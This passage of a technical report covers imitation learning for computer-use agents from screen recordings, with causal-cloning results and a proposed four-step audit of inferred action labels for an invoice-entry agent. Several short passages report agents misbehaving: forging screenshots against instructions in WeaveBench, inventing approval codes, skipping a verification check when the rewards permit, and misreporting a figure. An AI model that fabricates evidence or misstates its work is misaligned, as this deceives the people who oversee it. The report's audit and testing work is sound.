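| Task | Expert | Behavior cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
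| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

SQIL and IQ-Learn let the agent practice in the maze and reward it for behaving like the expert. This helps on long routes, where a cloned policy drifts into places the expert never visited. But practice didn't fix the compass problem. During training, when the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the ordinary versions, which used every input, did about as well as the causal versions. When the wind changed, the ordinary versions never reached the goal in either ant maze. The results for the humanoid in the large maze are too close together to rank the methods.

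Ignoring the compass can lower an agent's success rate when the readings are mostly right. GAIL trains an agent until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. In the medium ant maze, with the disturbance at 15% of its full strength, GAIL reached the goal 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. Ordinary cloning still did much worse with the compass, reaching the goal 47.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% without it.

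These are strong results for removing a visible cue that misleads the policy, but weaker evidence about missing knowledge. The ant's orientation is hidden, so the exact condition for imitation doesn't hold, but the other readings contain enough information to find the way. Nothing else on the clerk's screen gives any information about a fresh six-digit code.

The method also assumes that hidden influences fade within a fixed number of steps, and windows of one to ten steps worked best. Tagor and colleagues say that persistent hidden goals would violate this assumption. A manager's instruction that applies all day is an example of such a goal.

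*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) deals with both facts that only the expert observed and noise that neither the expert nor the learner observed. Its method uses the earlier part of each trajectory to separate the expert's rule from the noise, and it outperformed previous causal methods on simulated robots. The method might suit the manager's instruction, which leaves traces in the morning's bookings, but a random code leaves no trace before the clerk types it.

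### Can anyone draw this diagram for office work?

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) propose that an agent should maintain a causal model, such as a diagram, of its environment. A company could probably supply one for a single well-documented process. For example, a written procedure for staff to phone the supplier about new bank details already includes the important causal links.

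But whoever draws the diagram has to know about the phone call. If the procedure doesn't mention it and nobody asks the clerk, the diagram will lack an arrow, and the method will wrongly classify cloning as safe. Tagor and colleagues warn that a missing arrow can lead to a biased policy, and they describe learning the diagram from data as an open problem. A developer who finds out about the call may no longer need the diagram, since the obvious next step is to add the call to the agent's instructions.

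A full diagram isn't feasible for web video, because thousands of people recorded the tutorials in many different programs, and most of those people aren't available for questions. The diagrams also connect named quantities such as "supplier's answer", while a policy receives pixels. A rough diagram of one form can still be useful. Two arrows, one from the text message to the digits and one from the text message to the program's response, are enough to show that no amount of cloning will produce a working code.

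### Supplying the context, dropping the step or asking

The most direct remedy is to record the missing context. If the recording includes the clerk's phone, the policy can learn to copy the code from the message. This works only if the agent can also read such messages when it does the job. Otherwise the policy learns to depend on an input it won't have.

A company can instead limit the demonstrator to the information the agent will have, for example by sending approval codes to an inbox on the recorded computer. Weihs and colleagues found that students in a two-dimensional version of their corridor task learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. The phone call is harder to bring onto the screen, but the clerk could type the supplier's answer into the form before clicking Approve.

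Developers can also leave such steps out of the training loss. This stops the policy from learning to invent codes but doesn't teach it what to do at the empty field. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, reduces the weight of these steps automatically. It trains an extra policy that has only the student's view and measures how well that policy reproduces the teacher's action. The student imitates the teacher where the extra policy succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails.

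"Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination" illustrates the benefit of its method, ADVISOR, with an example involving four doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which the student can learn by trial and error. One of the other three gives a reward of 2 and two give a penalty of 2, but only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the best door. A student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three at random and averages −0.67, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. Further training with rewards is slow to help, because the student first has to unlearn picking among those doors and then find the code by chance. Across 13 tasks, including navigation in realistic 3D homes, ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, rewards alone and fixed combinations of the two.

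On the clerk's recordings, this approach would probably catch the code and miss the phone call. The extra policy gives the right digit only a 10% chance, so that step would get less weight. But it predicts the click on Approve with 95% confidence, so the student would keep imitating that click. The method might also discard harmless steps that are hard to predict, such as the wording of an email.

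The agent could learn to ask the user. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a method for correcting unsafe reasoning in computer-use agents, includes this behavior in its instructions for writing training examples. When the screen shows a two-factor login, a CAPTCHA or a biometric check, the agent should reason that it must stop and let the user deal with it. An approval-code field could be handled the same way. The need for a phone call is harder to recognize, because no message on the screen requests one.

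Someone has to write these examples, because the clerk never asks for a code. Suppose developers replace the clerk's digits with "ask the user" in a share m of the recordings. The policy then asks with probability m and gives each possible first digit a probability of (1 − m)/10. An agent that always takes the most probable action will ask once m exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The approval step requires changes to far more recordings. Clicking Approve has a probability of 0.95 × (1 − m), so the same agent won't call the supplier first until m exceeds about 49%.

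A demonstrator's corrections can repeat the same problem. If the agent stops at the code field and the clerk takes over, the clerk looks at the phone and types the right digits. That gives the policy another example of typing a code it can't know, and Weihs and colleagues' averaging result applies to it as it does to the original recordings. The clerk should instead do what they would do if they could see only the agent's screen, which is to ask for the code.

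Practice with rewards can teach an agent to make the phone call if the practice environment contains fake invoices, a supplier to call and a score that arrives promptly. With the scores used earlier, approving every invoice averages −4.05 and rejecting every invoice averages 0. Calling first and then acting on the answer averages 0.95 minus any penalty for the call, so the agent has a reason to call as long as the penalty is less than 0.95. If the developers leave out the fake invoices, approving without a call always scores 1, and the agent learns to skip the check.

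## Auditing the labels and the agent

An audit has to check both the inferred labels and the trained agent, because an agent can learn to invent approval codes even when every label is correct. Suppose a company has 2,000 hours of screen video of clerks entering invoices, with no input logs. The company used an inverse dynamics model (IDM) to label the actions, then trained an agent on the labeled video. Researchers have published versions of many of the checks in the four-step audit below, but combining them to look for invisible steps is a proposal.

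### Step 1: Log new sessions and score the IDM

The company can't score the labels on its old videos directly. It can have clerks work for a few more days in the same programs with an input log running, run the IDM on the new videos, and compare its labels with the log. Lu and colleagues tested VideoAgentTrek's detector this way and reported a score for each action type.

The logger needs testing first. In *DuckTrack*, Andrews, Tadepalli and colleagues had their logger play back its own recordings of a person using an online stopwatch. Playback added an average timing error of about one millisecond or less. They estimated that the start of the video was uncertain by about ten milliseconds, a third of a frame at 30 frames a second. However, the logger missed trackpad gestures and some games' mouse input. *A design, tests and considerations for improving keystroke and mouse loggers* (2013)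 describes how to check a logger's timing against an external clock. The company can also list the clerk's shortcuts, press each one in the accounting program and check that it appears in the log.

The company should then count every logged action, including those with no visible effect. This part is a proposal, and many existing methods do the opposite. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) uses a labeling prompt that accepts a click or typing only when there is "clear, observable evidence" of it. p(doom)'s scoring rules exclude actions that nobody could predict from the clip.

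Cleaning the log can also remove invisible steps. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs*, delete any copy action that isn't followed by a paste before the next copy. This suits their goal of finding office routines that software could repeat. In an audit, it would delete the copy someone makes as a precaution before submitting a long form, so the company should score the IDM against the uncleaned log.

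Scoring each action twice would separate serious errors from harmless ones. One score would require the inputs to match, such as Ctrl+S, and the other only the results. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could help with the second score. It translates logged actions into a shared vocabulary, so that clicking Save and pressing Ctrl+S both count as saving. Its labels agreed with people's on 77% to 87% of 2,342 actions, depending on the type of label, so someone would still need to check the disputed cases.

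For web tutorials, the company can't ask the original demonstrators for new sessions. For *VideoGUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), five people watched tutorials and reproduced the results while software logged their input. An auditor could do the same while recording the screens, then run the IDM on the recordings. The logs wouldn't show which keys the original demonstrator pressed, since someone reproducing the result may use a menu instead.

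#### How certain is a recall of 0.08?

VideoAgentTrek's detector had a recall of 0.08 on 842 logged key presses. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. The Wilson formula, which works well for small proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.08, n = 842 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 6.4% to 10.0%, so even at the upper end the detector misses 90% of presses.

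The formula assumes the presses are independent, but presses by the same person in the same program tend to be alike. Suppose the 842 presses came from 40 recordings, about 21 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within a recording. They would then carry as much information as about 168 independent presses (842 / (1 + 20 × 0.2)), and the interval would widen to between 4.8% and 13.1%. An hour of recording from each of 30 clerks therefore provides more information than 30 hours from one clerk.

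The company also needs to measure recall for copies separately, since the recall for all key presses includes visible ones such as Enter. If the IDM finds none of 50 logged copies, its recall could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)).

#### How an overall F1 score hides the problem

VideoAgentTrek's detector has an overall F1 score of 0.78. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (reported events + logged events).

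The published figures for each action type are enough to estimate what this score would be if only the detector's performance on key presses changed.

| Key presses that the detector reports | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| 177, of which about 70 are right (the published result) | 0.78 |
| All 842, with no false detections | 0.81 |

A detector that never reported a key press would get the same score, and a perfect one would gain only three points. (The calculation uses 16,298 reported events, the sum of the rows in the published table. The table's printed total is 1,000 higher, which looks like a misprint because it doesn't fit the published F1.) Averaging the F1 scores of the five action types with equal weight gives 0.64. That is a better warning, but only the separate key-press score, 0.14, shows where the problem is.

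Step 1 is fairly cheap. The logs that Lu and colleagues used for training contain about 17 keyboard shortcuts an hour. If one in five is a copy, collecting 100 copies would take about 30 hours and cost about $600 at Baker and colleagues' rate of $20 an hour. Setting up the logger and protecting private data would cost extra.

The new sessions may not resemble the old ones, especially if clerks work differently when they know a log is running. Step 1 also can't detect off-screen context, such as the approval code on the clerk's phone, because the IDM labels the digits correctly.

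### Step 2: Replay the labels in a virtual machine

A replay check runs the inferred actions from the same starting state and compares the result with the recording. The idea comes from software testing. USI's *GUI Capture & Replay Tools* explains that testers record a person's clicks and key presses, then replay them on a changed version of the program to see whether it still works.

In *Sharingan*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how well general models that process images and text could infer actions from frames of desktop recordings. The models listed clicks, selections, scrolls, drags and typing. In short test videos, the best model, GPT-4o, found 83% of the actions when only the type had to be right, and 71% when the details also had to be right. In YouTube videos, the second figure fell to 53%.

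They then replayed the inferred actions for nine of the short videos, mostly with clicks and typing, and six reached the right result. This was a useful demonstration, but six successes out of nine are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 88%. It also provides little evidence about invisible steps, because shortcuts weren't in the system's action set and the team had removed videos with keyboard actions other than typing from its YouTube test set.

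Virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, make it easier to start every replay from the same state. Standard Intelligence saves a machine's full memory and copies it to other machines. Copying only the disk would lose the clipboard, which is normally in memory. The company can run more than a million attempts an hour on 80,000 machines. It built this system to test agents, but the system would also suit checking labels by replay.

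The invoice company could proceed as follows. This procedure is a proposal.

1. Put a marker such as "OLD-0000" on the clipboard and save a snapshot of the virtual machine, including its memory.
2. Have the clerk enter an invoice in that machine while the log and the screen recorder run.
3. Restore the snapshot and replay the *logged* actions. If the result differs from the clerk's, something is wrong with the replay itself, so this session can't test the labels.
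4. Restore the snapshot again and replay the *inferred* actions.
5. Compare the two replays after each action, including the screen, the clipboard, the program in front, the files and the accounting database.

Without the marker, a missing copy would go unnoticed if the clipboard already held the right number. The table shows the expected results of the comparison.

| Label | Difference on the screen | Difference elsewhere in the machine |
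|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+C missing | None until the paste, which inserts "OLD-0000" | The clipboard still holds "OLD-0000" |
| Ctrl+S missing | None, if the program gives no sign of saving | The database has no new invoice |
| Alt+Tab labeled as a click on a link | The wrong window is in front | The browser has opened a page |
| F8 macro labeled as typing the address | None once the address is complete | None |
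| Approval code labeled correctly | None | None |

The macro's label passes the replay even though it is wrong, but the error is harmless. The replay can't show that the clerk in the last row got the code from a phone, because it types the recorded code, which the test program has to accept again for the replay to work.

Good evidence supports checking more than the screen. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that decides whether an agent has completed a task. It can inspect files, databases and system services, so it can detect an edit that the agent never saved. On OSWorld, it wrongly accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, compared with 27.9% for a model that judged from screen images. It also recognized slightly fewer successful attempts, 71.3% compared with 75.0%, partly because it can decline to give a verdict, which the scoring counted as a rejection. The verifier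 gathers its evidence over several rounds, so access to files may not explain the whole improvement. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that recorded screens aren't always enough when success depends on hidden state.

The replay should use the exact keys and positions in the labels. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's actions and re-aims them if the interface has changed. Re-aiming helps complete a task, but in an audit it could correct a wrong click position and hide the error. The tool that Chen and colleagues used has the same drawback, because it takes actions described in words and finds the button itself.

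#### Why reviewers accept wrong labels

Lu and colleagues asked reviewers whether each inferred action would plausibly produce the change on the screen. This takes much less work than a replay, but the reviewers estimate only P(frames | label), the chance of these frames if the label is right. An auditor needs P(label | frames), the chance that the label is right given these frames.

In the autosave example, pressing Ctrl+S would remove the "unsaved" mark, so a reviewer would probably accept every Ctrl+S label, even though only 61% of them are right.

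Reviewers would also accept a label that records a click on the taskbar when the user pressed Alt+Tab, or a click on Save when the user pressed Ctrl+S. Such a label is harmless if the click works. Replaying the click tests this. For example, if the menu is closed, clicking where the Save button would be doesn't save the file.

People also miss small differences in text. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported an improvement of 6.2% when the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%, and warns that human reviewers are likely to miss such errors. An invoice number from the previous invoice is just as easy to overlook, but a program that compares the two databases would find it immediately.

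The main work in a replay check is building a test copy of the accounting system with invented suppliers and invoices. After that, each replay takes only a few minutes of computer time. The check doesn't work for most web videos because nobody has the demonstrator's starting files, which is why Chen and colleagues couldn't replay their YouTube videos.

### Step 3: Search for effects without causes

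Steps 1 and 2 use new recordings, but the company trained its agent on the old ones. The company can search the old recordings for changes that have no labeled cause. This search is a proposal, but Leno and colleagues use similar rules to look for copies without a paste when they clean logs. An auditor would instead look for pastes without a copy.

| Pattern in the recording | Step that may be missing | Other explanation |
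|---|---|---|
| A paste with no earlier copy | Ctrl+C | The clerk copied the text before the recording began |
| A new window in front with no input | Alt+Tab | The program opened the window itself |
| The "unsaved" mark disappears with no save | Ctrl+S | Autosave |
| A whole address appears with no paste | A paste or a macro | The program filled in the field |
| The clerk types digits that haven't been on the screen | Reading a phone or a sheet of paper | The clerk remembered the number |

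The search should also compare the pasted text with the text the clerk selected at the last labeled copy. Otherwise, one copy at 9 a.m. would seem to explain every paste for the rest of the day.

Some pastes have no matching copy because the clerk copied the text before the recording began. The logged sessions from step 1 show how often this happens. Suppose it happens for 3% of pastes in those sessions, and the old labels contain 1,000 pastes, of which only 80 have a matching copy. With perfect labels, about 970 of the old pastes would have one, so the old labels are missing about 890 copies.

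The search for pastes with no earlier copy fails if the IDM makes two errors that are consistent with each other. If it misses copies and also labels every paste as typing, the search has no pastes to flag. If it invents a copy, that copy can hide a false paste. The search also can't detect a missed copy if the user copied something as a precaution and never pasted it.

#### Hiding the later frames

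The company can also run the IDM twice on the same moment, once with the full clip and once with the clip cut off shortly after it, and check whether the label changes. This is a proposed way to audit a dataset. Choi and colleagues varied the amount of later video to measure overall accuracy.

Suppose the IDM gives the clerk's Ctrl+C a probability of 98% when the clip includes the paste and 40% when it ends before the paste. The label depends on the paste. That isn't an error, but the company should check that the earlier frames or the user's instruction give the agent a reason to copy.

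A label that stays the same when the later frames are removed can be more suspicious than one that changes. If the program gives no sign of saving and the IDM labels a Ctrl+S either way, the label is probably based on how often people save at that point. The company can check these labels against the logs from step 1 to see how many are right.

The cut clips should look like ordinary short recordings. Replacing the later frames with black images could change the labels simply because the IDM was never trained on black images. The test is informative about the clerk's copy only if the IDM's window is long enough to include the paste.

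Searching existing labels takes almost no computing time, and running the IDM again on a sample takes some. Checking the results takes the most time. At one minute each, 300 suspicious moments take five hours. The search can flag six digits with no visible source but can't show where they came from. It would miss the clerk's phone call to the supplier unless someone also searched for long pauses before an approval.

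### Step 4: Change one thing and run the agent

Errors in the labels don't always harm the agent, and an agent trained on correct labels can still perform badly. The last step is therefore to test the finished agent by changing one part of its surroundings at a time, leaving the policy fixed, to find which cues it relies on. De Haan and colleagues used interventions for a different purpose, to find which cues a policy should rely on.

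Published robustness tests also change the interface, but mostly to make tasks harder in general. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual noise caused a relative drop in success rate of 6.6% for Claude Computer Use and 62.5% for AppAgent. *AgentHijack* (2026) includes tests with overlapping windows. A lower success rate in such a test shows that an agent is fragile, but it doesn't show that the agent pastes whenever a field is highlighted. The following tests for the invoice agent are proposals.

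| What changes | Expected behavior | Failure that the test detects |
|---|---|---|
| The clipboard starts with the right number, an old number or nothing | The form gets the right number every time | The agent skips the copy and pastes what is already there |
| The number field is already highlighted, and the email is still unread | The agent opens the email first | A highlighted field is the agent's cue to paste |
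| The approval code is in an open message, or nowhere on the computer | The agent types the code in the first case and asks for it in the second | The agent invents a code |
| Autosave is on or off | The invoice is in the database at the end | The agent has learned to wait instead of saving |

The score should depend on the result. An agent that reads the number and types it into the form should pass the clipboard test, even if it never presses Ctrl+C.

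An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the same OSWorld tasks repeatedly and used paired statistical tests to compare conditions. Pairing helps because some invoices are harder than others, and it compares the conditions on the same invoice.

Suppose the company runs 20 invoices twice, first with the right number on the clipboard and then with an old one.

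| | Right with the old number on the clipboard | Wrong with the old number on the clipboard |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the right number on the clipboard** | 5 | 12 |
| **Wrong with the right number on the clipboard** | 1 | 2 |

The agent enters 17 invoices correctly in the first condition and 6 in the second. The test uses only the 13 invoices with different results, 12 of which the agent enters correctly only in the first condition. If the clipboard made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to be correct in either condition, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would have a probability of 2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³, or about 0.3%. The agent is almost certainly using what was on the clipboard when it started.

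The company should also test how the agent uses the record of its earlier actions. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) found that agents could still complete tasks when the text describing earlier steps was out of order, but that irrelevant or conflicting text misled most of them. An agent that ignores the order could fail at the clerk's task, because a copy is useful only if the agent made it after selecting the new number. To test this, the company could add an earlier copy action to the record and check whether the agent still copies the new number.

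#### Testing whether the agent asks

An agent shouldn't be faulted for not knowing a code that only the clerk's phone displays. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an agent with the best policy that has the same information. An action counts as a hallucination if the agent prefers it to the best available action even though it is worse by more than a set tolerance. In practice, the standard is human experts who receive only the agent's information. An expert at the invoice agent's screen would ask for the code, so the agent makes an error if it invents one.

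The company has to run this test both with and without the code on the screen. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants on tasks such as booking flights, lets the agent ask the user questions. It points out that an agent could succeed at every task by asking before each step, but this would constantly interrupt the user. A good invoice agent always asks when the code is missing and never asks when the code is in an open message. An agent that always asks hasn't learned to look for the code.

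Telling the agent that it may stop isn't enough. In *WeaveBench* (2026), agents had to provide screenshots as evidence of their work. Their instructions prohibited forgery and let them submit a note, for fewer points, if they couldn't take a screenshot. Some forged screenshots anyway. The company should therefore test what its agent does at the empty code field, even if the agent has been instructed to ask.

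Running 20 invoices five times in each of ten conditions takes 1,000 attempts. At two minutes each, that is 33 hours on one virtual machine, or less than two hours on 20. Designing the conditions takes longer. If the agent skips the copy, the cause may be that the labels lack it or that training went badly. The scores from step 1 help to tell these apart. Above all, the company can test only for the information it knows about. If nobody has told the auditor about the phone calls, the auditor won't run a test with a fake invoice.

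### Ask the demonstrators

Only the people in the recordings can fill that gap. Interviewing people and watching them work are established ways to find office routines to automate, but Leno and colleagues note that these methods are expensive in large organizations and tend to miss less common routines. Basing the questions on the suspicious moments from step 3 would save time.

The auditor can play a recording back to the clerk and stop at those moments. Researchers call this prompted recall. The developers of Inputlog, a keystroke-logging program, advise researchers who use this method to make a screen recording as well, because replaying a session from the log alone is prone to errors. Useful questions for the clerk would include:

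- Where did you get these six digits?
- What were you doing during these four minutes?
- What would have made you click Reject here?

The last question matters most for rare events, because a recording in which the supplier confirmed the bank details doesn't show that the clerk would have refused otherwise.

Ten one-hour interviews take ten hours of the clerks' time and at least as much of the auditor's. They work best soon after the recording, before people forget, but even then a clerk may leave out a habit that seems too obvious. Short notes written during the work would record some of these habits. A clerk could press a key each time they use a phone, a sheet of paper or a colleague's advice.

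The makers of web tutorials are seldom available, but asking other people to reproduce a tutorial, as Lin and colleagues did, could provide some of the same information. If several people get stuck at the same field, the tutorial's maker probably used something that isn't in the video. This test wouldn't reveal the phone call, because anyone can click Approve without making one. If a clerk mentions the call in an interview, the company can add invoices with new bank details to step 4 and check that the agent asks someone to call the supplier before approving them.
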